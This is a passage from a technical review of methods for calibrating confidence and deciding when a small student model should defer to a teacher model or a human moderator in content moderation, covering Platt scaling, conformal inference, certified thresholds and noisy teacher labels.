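Temperature scaling divides z, the difference between the student's two logits, by a constant. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b and fits a and b to labelled posts by logistic regression, so it can undo both kinds of drift in the earlier example. Setting a = 0.5 reverses a doubling of every z, and setting b = −1.5 reverses a shift of 1.5. Only the correction for the shift changes how posts rank by confidence.

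This works only if the input to Platt scaling is the probability of one particular class. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, fits a and b to the model's confidence in its own answer, whichever answer that is. If a is positive, this correction can't reorder the answers, so it leaves the deferral curve unchanged.

Shen tested eleven language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and had them write their confidence as a number. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 but it is right less than half the time, its calibration error must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, so temperature scaling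 couldn't bring its error below 0.276. The best temperature gave an error of 0.283. Platt scaling cut the error to 0.060, but the scores were no more useful for deferral, because the model's confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

To follow a changing student, the operator has to refit the correction on recent labels. A short window of labels gives a noisy estimate, and a long one describes an earlier student. Suppose the student is right on 90% of posts in one confidence range, and this share falls by one percentage point for every 100 labels from that range. The average over the last n labels lags by about n/2 labels:

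| Labels in the window | Typical error from chance | Error from lag | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 0.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 250 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 5.0 points | 5.1 points |

The best window here is about 260 labels. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long. With only about 50 labels per range, as in the forum run, a window of 260 would never fill. Platt scaling needs fewer labels because it pools all the ranges to fit two numbers.

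### Online Platt scaling and calibeating

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update a and b after every label. If f is the classifier's original probability that the label y is 1, and p is the corrected one, the gradient of the log loss is

g = (p − y) · (logit f, 1)

where logit f = ln(f / (1 − f)). Their preferred update, the online Newton step, adds the matrix ggᵀ to a running total A and then moves (a, b) by −A⁻¹g/γ. They set γ to 0.1 and start A at 100 times the identity matrix. Suppose the first input has f = 0.9 but its label is 0. Then a falls from 1 to 0.81 and b from 0 to −0.09, so the next input with the same f gets a corrected probability of 0.85.

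The guarantee compares the total log loss with that of the best fixed pair (a, b) in hindsight. If every f lies between 0.01 and 0.99 and the best pair satisfies a² + b² ≤ B², with B at least 1, then after T inputs (at least 10)

regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) ln T + 1

With B = 2 and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 505, or 0.05 per input. Gupta and Ramdas keep the classifier fixed, but the bound depends only on the sequence of scores and labels, so it would also cover a student that changes between posts. Its weakness is that it compares the algorithm only with a fixed correction. If the student needs a = 0.67 early in the stream and a = 0.33 later, no single value is right for both periods, and matching the best compromise achieves little. Gupta and Ramdas suggest algorithms that control regret on recent data as future work.

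Even the best Platt correction can be miscalibrated, so "Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating" adds a second step, calibeating, which groups forecasts into bins. If online Platt scaling gives a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and 85% of earlier inputs in that bin had the label 1, the new forecast is 0.85. This version had the lowest calibration error in the paper's experiments but has no calibration guarantee. Another version chooses its forecasts partly at random. With bins of width ε, its expected calibration error after T inputs is at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√T), even if an adversary chooses the labels. For ten bins, this bound is 0.25 after 10,000 inputs and 0.07 after a million.

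Gupta and Ramdas created drift in four real datasets by sorting them, for example ordering bank customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling had lower calibration error than both the original classifier and a single Platt fit, and slightly lower error than periodic refitting. In some synthetic streams, periodic refitting had much higher error than online Platt scaling. In those streams, each refit used all the labels since the start, so old data increasingly outweighed new data.

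These experiments revealed every label. In a cascade without random checks, the averages in the most confident bins would stop changing, and online Platt scaling would have to extrapolate to those scores.

### Moving the cut-off after every error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust a cut-off instead of the scores. Conformal methods return a set of plausible labels. A label enters the set if its score, such as 1 minus its probability, is no higher than a chosen quantile of the scores that true labels received on earlier data. The working level αₜ determines the quantile, and a lower level gives larger sets. After each input, the update is

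αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.05 and a step of 0.01, an error lowers the working level by 0.0095, from 0.05 to 0.0405. A correct set raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen correct sets therefore cancel one error, and the level holds steady when one set in 20 is wrong.

The working level can never fall below −γ or rise above 1 + γ, because at the extremes the set contains every label or none. Adding up the updates then gives

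|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

Starting at α₁ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 96/T, so after 10,000 inputs the error rate must lie between 4.04% and 5.96%. The bound needs no assumption about the data and holds even if the model that produces the scores changes at every step, so it suits a changing student better than any other guarantee in this section.

But this guarantee covers only the long-run average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, so it doesn't ensure that the system defers the right posts. A larger step reacts to drift faster and tightens the bound, but it also makes the sets swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. Their method kept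 coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

A cascade could answer when the set contains one label and defer when it contains both. The 5% target would then apply to errors as a share of all posts, not as a share of the posts the student answers. If the student answered only 20% of the stream, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the target.

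Feedback is a more serious problem. If the system receives a label only when it defers, and it defers only when the set contains both possible labels, every set it can check is correct automatically. Each label received then raises the working level by 0.0005, until the system answers nearly everything. Weighted random checks of the student's answers would avoid this.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies abstention with similar partial feedback. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that feedback on answered inputs alone can't support a guarantee at every moment under arbitrary shift. A cascade without random checks gets feedback only on deferred inputs, which provides no direct evidence about the student's answers. Kotte also reports that adaptive conformal inference failed on 14 of 16 transfers between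 datasets. This result is poor evidence against the method, because the update as printed lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which makes the system answer more.

### Thresholds with a finite-sample guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets a confidence threshold that limits errors among the answers the system keeps. A model predicts which of two texts people would prefer, and if its confidence is below the threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model. The method needs a set of human-labeled calibration examples (usually 500), a maximum error rate α and a permitted probability δ of exceeding that rate.

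For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the n calibration examples above the threshold and the k errors among them. It then finds R, the largest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability at least δ. The threshold passes if R is at most α. With α and δ both at 0.10 and n = 100, five errors give an R of 9.1%, which passes, and six give 10.3%, which fails. The search starts at a high threshold such as 0.999, moves down in small steps and stops at the first failure. The last threshold that passed keeps the true error rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

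For a cascade, Jung and colleagues divide δ by the number of models and repeat the procedure for each model, using the calibration examples that earlier models passed on. The final model must also be able to abstain. In an online cascade where the teacher answers everything it receives, the guarantee would cover only the student's answers.

On a set of chatbot comparisons, the method met a target of 85% agreement with people in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits, and it judged 63.2% of the comparisons. A single GPT-4 judge with a confidence threshold of 0.85 met the target in 0.1% of splits. That threshold would be right if GPT-4's confidence were calibrated. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without an upper bound, met the target in 54.4% of splits.

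The guarantee assumes that the judge stays the same and that new inputs resemble the calibration examples. Suppose an operator certifies a threshold of 0.90 for a student, and an update then doubles every z. Posts that had a confidence of 0.75 now reach 0.90 and pass. The old error count excludes these posts, so it no longer bounds the error rate.

If the stream hasn't changed and the student never trained on the calibration posts, the operator can recalibrate without new labels by running the new student on the same posts and repeating the search. But each new threshold has its own chance of failing. To have a 90% chance that all the thresholds from 20 updates hold, the operator could use δ = 0.005 for each, which reduces the permitted errors in 100 posts from five to two. This correction isn't strictly valid in an online cascade, because the threshold chosen on the calibration posts affects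 which posts the teacher labels, so each new student depends indirectly on the calibration posts.

Wu and colleagues set their thresholds by this method and leave them fixed while the weak model's prompts improve. They allow δ values between 0.6 and 0.8, so the guarantee can fail more often than it holds. On MetaMath, the weak model's error rate on the answers it kept exceeded the 40% target until it received strategies. On NASA history, the error rate exceeded the 20% target with or without strategies.

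Strict error limits are hard to certify even for fixed models. With 200 calibration questions per task and a 20% error limit, Shen could certify a threshold for only three of 22 combinations of model and task. With a 10% limit, Shen could certify none. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly but still failed at 20%, which shows how much a small calibration set limits the method. With thresholds chosen on science questions, all five models tested also exceeded the 20% limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points before calibration.

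If the student must answer a minimum share of posts, no threshold can meet some error targets. Kotte shows that a student with an overall error rate of μ must defer at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of posts to keep the error rate among its own answers at or below α. With μ = 20% and α = 5%, it must defer at least 15.8% of posts, even if its confidence ranks every wrong answer below every correct one.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines certification with updates. It keeps an update only if the update significantly improves accuracy on new held-out examples and lowers accuracy on older kinds of input by no more than five points. It then certifies a threshold for the new kind of input. Each step needs a batch of labelled data, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of input the system hasn't seen. In 27 tests on shifted data with a limit of 10% errors, the error rate exceeded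 the limit in three to five tests with certified thresholds on a learned risk score, compared with five to 15 with thresholds on maximum probability. The cautious updates gave the best accuracy for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but a model with 4 billion was slightly less accurate with them than with simpler training methods.

*StreamLTT* (2026) treats adaptation and certification as complementary stages. Predictions can change over time, but the certificate covers a fixed set of policies. For an online cascade, this suggests updating in batches and certifying each new version before deploying it.

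### Learning thresholds from human answers

In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar learn three thresholds during service: one for passing a question from the small model to the large one, and one for each model to call the human. The models themselves don't change. The objective is

1 − expected accuracy + λ_c · computing cost + λ_a · P(human answers)

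where λ_c and λ_a set the prices of computation and human help. They replace each yes-or-no threshold with a steep sigmoid curve, so that gradient descent can move the thresholds in small steps.

The system receives a true answer only when it calls the human. Expected accuracy in the published objective is the average calibrated confidence of the answers the models give, so it doesn't include the human's answers. They only determine which questions the system trains its thresholds on. The confidence scores come from a correction fitted to 100 labelled examples. If a student later became overconfident, the thresholds would adapt to the wrong scores unless the operator refitted that correction.

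The paper measures "regret" as the running total of this objective, not as the difference from the best policy in hindsight. Over 1,000 questions, a cascade of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters had a lower total than either model alone on three of four datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the advantage was unclear. The single models also learned their thresholds online, and the main comparison has no cascade with fixed thresholds, so the result is better evidence for using a cascade than for learning its thresholds online. The paper leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

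### Training the student to be unsure when it is wrong

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *GATEKEEPER*, change the student's scores by fine-tuning the student itself. After ordinary training, they use a loss with two parts:

loss = α · (cross-entropy on correct answers) + (1 − α) · (distance from uniform on wrong answers)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the error targets above. If the student gives "hateful" a probability of 0.7, the first part pushes that probability up when the student is right, and the second part pushes it towards 0.5 when the student is wrong. Unlike a threshold adjustment, this can change the order in which the cascade defers posts.

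Low values of α separated right answers from wrong ones better and improved deferral in image classifiers, language models and vision-language models, but usually made the student less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues report up to twice the deferral performance on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and up to ten times on school science questions. They measure performance as the gain over random deferral divided by the largest possible gain, so a tenfold improvement can start from a very low base.

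The new scores aren't probabilities of being right. For a two-class answer that is right with probability s, the confidence p that minimises the expected loss satisfies

p · ln(p / (1 − p)) = αs / ((1 − α)(1 − s))

With α = 0.1, an answer that is right half the time gets a confidence of 0.55, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.78. With α = 0.5, those confidences rise to 0.78 and above 0.999. The formula keeps answers in order of s, as a perfectly calibrated student would, so it can improve the ranking only by correcting a student whose scores were imperfect.

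Rabanser and colleagues fine-tune the student once and don't test whether the effect lasts through later updates. It probably wouldn't, because ordinary training on the teacher's labels raises the student's probability for each label, including on the uncertain posts that the cascade defers. The scores would drift from Gatekeeper's scale back towards the usual one, and a threshold set after fine-tuning would defer fewer posts.

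Using the Gatekeeper loss in every update might not solve this. Once the student fits all the posts in its training buffer, it makes no errors there, so the second part of the loss disappears, leaving only the part that raises confidence. The operator could apply the loss to each new post before the student has trained on it, but those posts would still come mostly from the range where the student is already unsure.

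Wrong labels would also move the student's confidence in the wrong direction. On posts like A in the earlier example, most disagreements are the teacher's mistakes, but each one would lower the student's confidence. Where the teacher is consistently wrong and the student has learned the same errors, the loss would count those errors as correct answers and raise the student's confidence in them.

### What the guarantees mean with a teacher's labels

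If the operator uses the teacher's labels in place of true ones, each guarantee becomes a statement about agreement with the teacher:

| Method | Labels it needs | Effect on the ranking | Guarantee against the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted temperature | Recent posts at all confidence levels | None with two classes | None |
| Online Platt scaling | Every post | Can reorder posts across the two classes | Log loss close to that of the best fixed correction |
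| Adaptive conformal inference | Every post | None; moves the cut-off | Average rate at which sets miss the teacher's label approaches the target |
| Certified threshold | A random sample kept out of training | None; sets the cut-off | Disagreement on kept posts stays under the limit with probability 1 − δ, until the next update |
| Thresholds learned from human answers | A calibration sample, then deferred inputs | None; moves the cut-offs | None |
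| Gatekeeper | Posts used for training | Changes it | None |

The student's agreement with the teacher only loosely limits its true error. Suppose a certified threshold keeps disagreement at 5% of the student's answers, and the teacher would be wrong on 16.7% of those posts, the same as its error rate on the whole forum. The student's error rate on them could then be anywhere from 11.7%, if every disagreement corrects a teacher error, to 21.7%, if the teacher is right in every disagreement. Conformal methods that correct for noisy labels can narrow this range, but only with information about how often the teacher is wrong.

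## Estimating when the teacher is wrong

An operator can compare the student's answers with the teacher's to see where they disagree. Telling which is right requires other information, such as labels from trusted people, answers from other models, or a record of how earlier answers turned out.

### A sample with verified labels

The most direct method is to draw posts at random from the whole stream, have several moderators agree on a label for each, and compare those labels with the teacher's. Suppose the operator verifies 400 forum posts, about 45 of them hateful. If the teacher mislabels 16.7% of each class, the standard error of its measured error rate is 2.0 percentage points for harmless posts but 5.6 points for hateful ones. Drawing half the sample from posts the teacher flagged and half from the rest would raise the number of hateful posts to about 82, but the operator would then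 have to weight the posts to correct for the uneven sampling.

Estimates for small groups need more care, because a teacher that is right on all three verified posts in a dialect is probably not always right on that dialect. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that judge pairs of texts. It models the accuracy of a judge that is right on c of n verified items as a Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1) distribution, whose mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Three right answers out of three give an estimate of 80%, and 37 out of 45 give 81% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

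The operator should also choose the groups before looking at the errors, because anyone who searches 400 posts for a group with many errors will probably find one, even if the errors are random. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which calibrates separately within groups of inputs, makes choosing the groups in advance a condition of its guarantee.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

The teacher's error rates by class form a noise-transition matrix, which gives the probability of each teacher label for each true label. Suppose the teacher flags 20% of harmless posts and misses 5% of hateful ones:

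| | Post is hateful | Post is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's label is "hateful" | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Teacher's label is "not hateful" | 0.05 | 0.80 |

If a post is hateful with probability q, the teacher labels it hateful with probability 0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.75q. Loss correction applies this formula to the student's estimate of q during training, so the loss is −ln(0.20 + 0.75q) when the teacher's label is "hateful" and −ln(0.80 − 0.75q) when it is not. If the teacher flags half of a group of similar posts, the loss is smallest at q = 0.40, whereas an uncorrected student would learn 0.50.

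The correction can change which posts the system defers. An uncorrected student might call one post "not hateful" with confidence 0.75 and another "hateful" with confidence 0.80. The correction raises the first confidence to 0.93 and leaves the second at 0.80, so their order reverses. If both classes have the same flip rate, the order stays the same and only the threshold needs to change.

A single matrix fails when the teacher's errors depend on the input. In the earlier example, the teacher flips 30% of labels on posts like A and 5% on posts like B, which averages 17.5% if the two are equally common. Correcting for that average raises the student's confidence from 0.68 to 0.78 on A and from 0.77 to 0.92 on B. The true values are 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, so the corrected scores still wrongly rank B above A. On the dialect posts that the teacher usually mislabels, correcting for an average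 flip rate of 16.7% raises the student's confidence in its mostly wrong answers from 0.86 to 1.

Using a separate matrix for each group would recover the right probabilities in all these cases, if the operator can recognise the groups and verify enough posts in each. A large network can still memorise individual labels even when the matrix is correct.

### Asking several teachers

An operator with few verified labels could instead buy a second opinion. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

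p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of those claims, but correlated errors could raise this to as much as 5%.

On the forum, about 61% of the posts that one teacher flags are harmless. Suppose a second teacher has the same error rates and the operator trusts a flag only when both teachers flag the post. If their errors were independent, 24% of the posts flagged by both would be harmless. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors in each class, 43% would be harmless.

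Choosing a teacher from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, using both the models' text answers and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations). With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates affected shared errors at least as much as the correlation did.

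Adding more teachers has diminishing returns. If k equally accurate models have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more could not raise that above 2.56. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test.

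Verified labels make a panel more useful. Li gives each judge's vote a weight of ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)), where c is the number of verified items the judge got right out of n. With 50 verified items, a judge that is right on 45 gets a weight of 2.04, one that is right on 30 gets 0.39, and one that is right on 15 gets −0.81, so its vote counts in reverse. Adding these weights assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so two copies of one teacher would count twice. Li therefore fits a further correction to the total. On one benchmark, a corrected panel of 174 models had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. But Li used half of the benchmark's 1,865 labelled pairs for calibration, far more than most operators could verify.

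*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also allows the correlation between agents' errors to differ between good and bad cases. It then describes how many votes to require when false acceptances and false rejections are not equally harmful, as in moderation.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. An operator could ask both teachers whether a post is hateful and, separately, whether it is harmless. If both teachers answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In tests on factual claims, such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the errors shared by the models' text answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check would miss the error of a teacher that consistently calls a harmless dialect hateful, because that teacher never contradicts itself.

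### Restoring the missing term

The best deferral rule compares the teacher's accuracy with the student's. In a two-class task, deferral changes the answer only where the teacher and student disagree, so an operator can estimate the difference in accuracy by verifying only those posts.

Suppose the operator runs both models on 100 random posts of each type in the earlier example (slang, ambiguous and long). The models disagree on about 128 of the 300, so only those need verified labels. The estimated gain from deferring has a standard error of about 7 percentage points for ambiguous posts and 5 for the others. If a call costs 0.10, the operator has roughly an 8% chance of wrongly concluding that ambiguous posts are worth deferring. Otherwise, the rule keeps them with the student and sends slang and long posts to the teacher.

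The teacher's results in the comparison stay valid while the student trains. After an update, the operator can run the new student on the same sample and verify any new disagreements, as long as the student never trains on those posts.

On some posts the student's answer is poor and the teacher's is no better, so keeping the post with the student doesn't solve the problem. To find such posts, the operator also has to verify some of the cases in which the models agree. The system can then consider options other than these two models. In *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) send each question to the agent with the lowest expected cost, which is a weighted probability of error plus a fee. An agent can be a person. An agent with a fee but no penalty for errors is equivalent to abstaining for a fixed fee.

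The table shows this rule applied to the forum, with a fee of 0.10 for the teacher, 0.25 for a moderator and 0.35 for giving no verdict. It includes a fourth type of post, in-jokes, on which both models are right 55% of the time. The moderator is right on 95% of posts of every type except the ambiguous ones, on which people split evenly.

| Type of post | Student | Teacher | Moderator | No verdict | Best choice |
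|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Teacher |
| Long | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Teacher |
| In-jokes | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Moderator |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.35 | No verdict |

In-jokes and ambiguous posts look alike to the two models, but a moderator can resolve only the in-jokes. Sending every difficult post to a moderator would therefore waste some of the moderator's time.

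Soen and colleagues build the comparison into the training of the deferral rule. They give more weight to the possible labels on which the expert does well, so the rule favours deferral when the uncertainty is among those labels. This method also requires true labels for training.

### Teachers whose accuracy changes

An estimate of the teacher's accuracy can go out of date if a provider replaces the model or a human expert gets tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies a tiring expert. Its optimal rule defers when the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's.

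Mou and colleagues estimate that chance with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one input to the next. The network receives features of the current input and a record of whether the expert's last verified answer was right. If the system didn't defer the previous input, the network keeps the last observed outcome. They compare it with a standard deferral model that doesn't account for time.

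They tested three tasks with simulated experts. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the expert's accuracy followed that of real annotators over a session. For chest X-rays, it followed a pattern from a study of radiologists' fatigue over a working week. For tweets containing hate speech or offensive language, they invented three patterns of accuracy. The X-ray results are AUROCs and the others are accuracies.

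| Task and expert | Standard deferral | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general patients | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

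Most of the gain on photographs came from learning the usual course of a session rather than from feedback about the expert's past answers. For annotator 454, this feedback added only 0.36 percentage points (standard error 0.21). The benefit fell to 0.15 points when outcomes arrived only every ten steps, 0.27 when 30% of outcomes were wrong, and 0.25 when three quarters were missing. For the other two annotators, feedback never added more than 0.05 points in these tests.

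Feedback helped more when the expert's behavior changed. During an unexpected 15-point drop in the expert's accuracy that lasted five steps, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators. But when Mou and colleagues continued the sessions ten steps beyond the training length, the recurrent model sometimes did worse than standard deferral, by up to 1.6 points. A simpler version had a separate deferral output for each time step and reused the last one for the extra steps. It did better than standard deferral throughout.

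The classifier doesn't learn during deployment, so these experiments combine a changing expert with a fixed student, the reverse of the usual online cascade. The simulated expert's accuracy depends only on time, not on the input. Replaying the annotators' real answers to photographs gave similar gains, although the smallest gain was not statistically significant.

### Deferral with partial feedback

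Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with random exploration. Its linear model scores every class and every available expert, and keeps learning while in use. On input t it takes a random action with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half. That is about 700 random actions over 10,000 inputs, compared with roughly 35 random calls in Nie and colleagues' forum run if their jump probability starts at 1. Some of the random actions give the user a randomly chosen label, which is probably undesirable in a moderation system.

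Under certain assumptions, the method's expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3). On CIFAR-10 images with human annotations, it was more accurate than a confidence-based baseline. But the system receives feedback on whether its answer was right even when it doesn't defer. A cascade would need user reports or verified checks to get that feedback.

A teacher with predictable errors can still be useful if the system learns to correct them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies this for numerical forecasts, such as those of a weather model that is always too warm. Early on, the system corrects the forecasts badly, so they look less valuable than they are. If it then stops buying them, it never learns the right correction. To prevent this, the paper's method bounds the error from unfinished learning and favours experts that might still prove worthwhile.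 On four data streams, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On the forum, the equivalent would be reversing the teacher's label on the dialect posts, where the teacher is wrong 90% of the time.

Correlated errors weaken a vote, but they can help a system track experts it hasn't consulted. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from past records how experts' forecasts move together. Within one regime of the model, if two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one reduces the variance of the estimate for the other by 64%. Like the method for correcting forecasts, this one observes the true outcome after every round.

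### Conformal methods with noisy labels

Random label errors make conformal methods too cautious. Suppose the teacher flips 15% of labels at random, and an operator uses adaptive conformal inference with a target error rate of 5%. Even if the student is always right, a set with one label will miss the teacher's label 15% of the time, while a set with both labels will never miss it. To keep the average at 5%, the method can give only a third of posts a single label, and the cascade defers the rest.

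Experiments with fixed models show the same effect. In *IntroConformal* (2026), flipping 15% of the calibration labels raised abstention from 25% to 77%, while the true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, far under the 10% target. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses language models to judge pairs of answers, found that many configurations answered almost nothing at 20% noise.

*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects the online update for a known rate of uniform noise. With two classes and 15% of labels flipped, a single-label set counts as 1.21 errors if it misses the teacher's label and −0.21 if it contains it. A set with both labels counts as zero. When the student's single answer is correct, the average count is 0.15 × 1.21 − 0.85 × 0.21, or zero. When it is wrong, the average is 1. The update therefore behaves on average as if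 the labels were correct, and the gap between the actual and target error rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

On ImageNet with 15% noise, the uncorrected method missed its 90% coverage target by 8.4 percentage points, and its prediction sets averaged 171 labels. The correction reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* uses a similar calculation to choose a fixed threshold from noisy validation labels. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) uses a full transition matrix, which allows for label errors that are more common between some classes than others.

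None of these corrections covers a teacher that is wrong about one recognisable kind of post. As with certified thresholds, the true error rate can exceed the error rate against the teacher's labels by as much as the teacher's own error rate, a limit that *Dual-Frontier* also derives. The teacher's error rate on the dialect posts is 90%, so the limit is almost useless there. For coverage to carry over in full to the true labels, *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) requires the true label to be at least as likely as the noisy one to enter the set at the chosen cut-off. The dialect posts violate this condition badly, because the student has learned the teacher's wrong labels for them.
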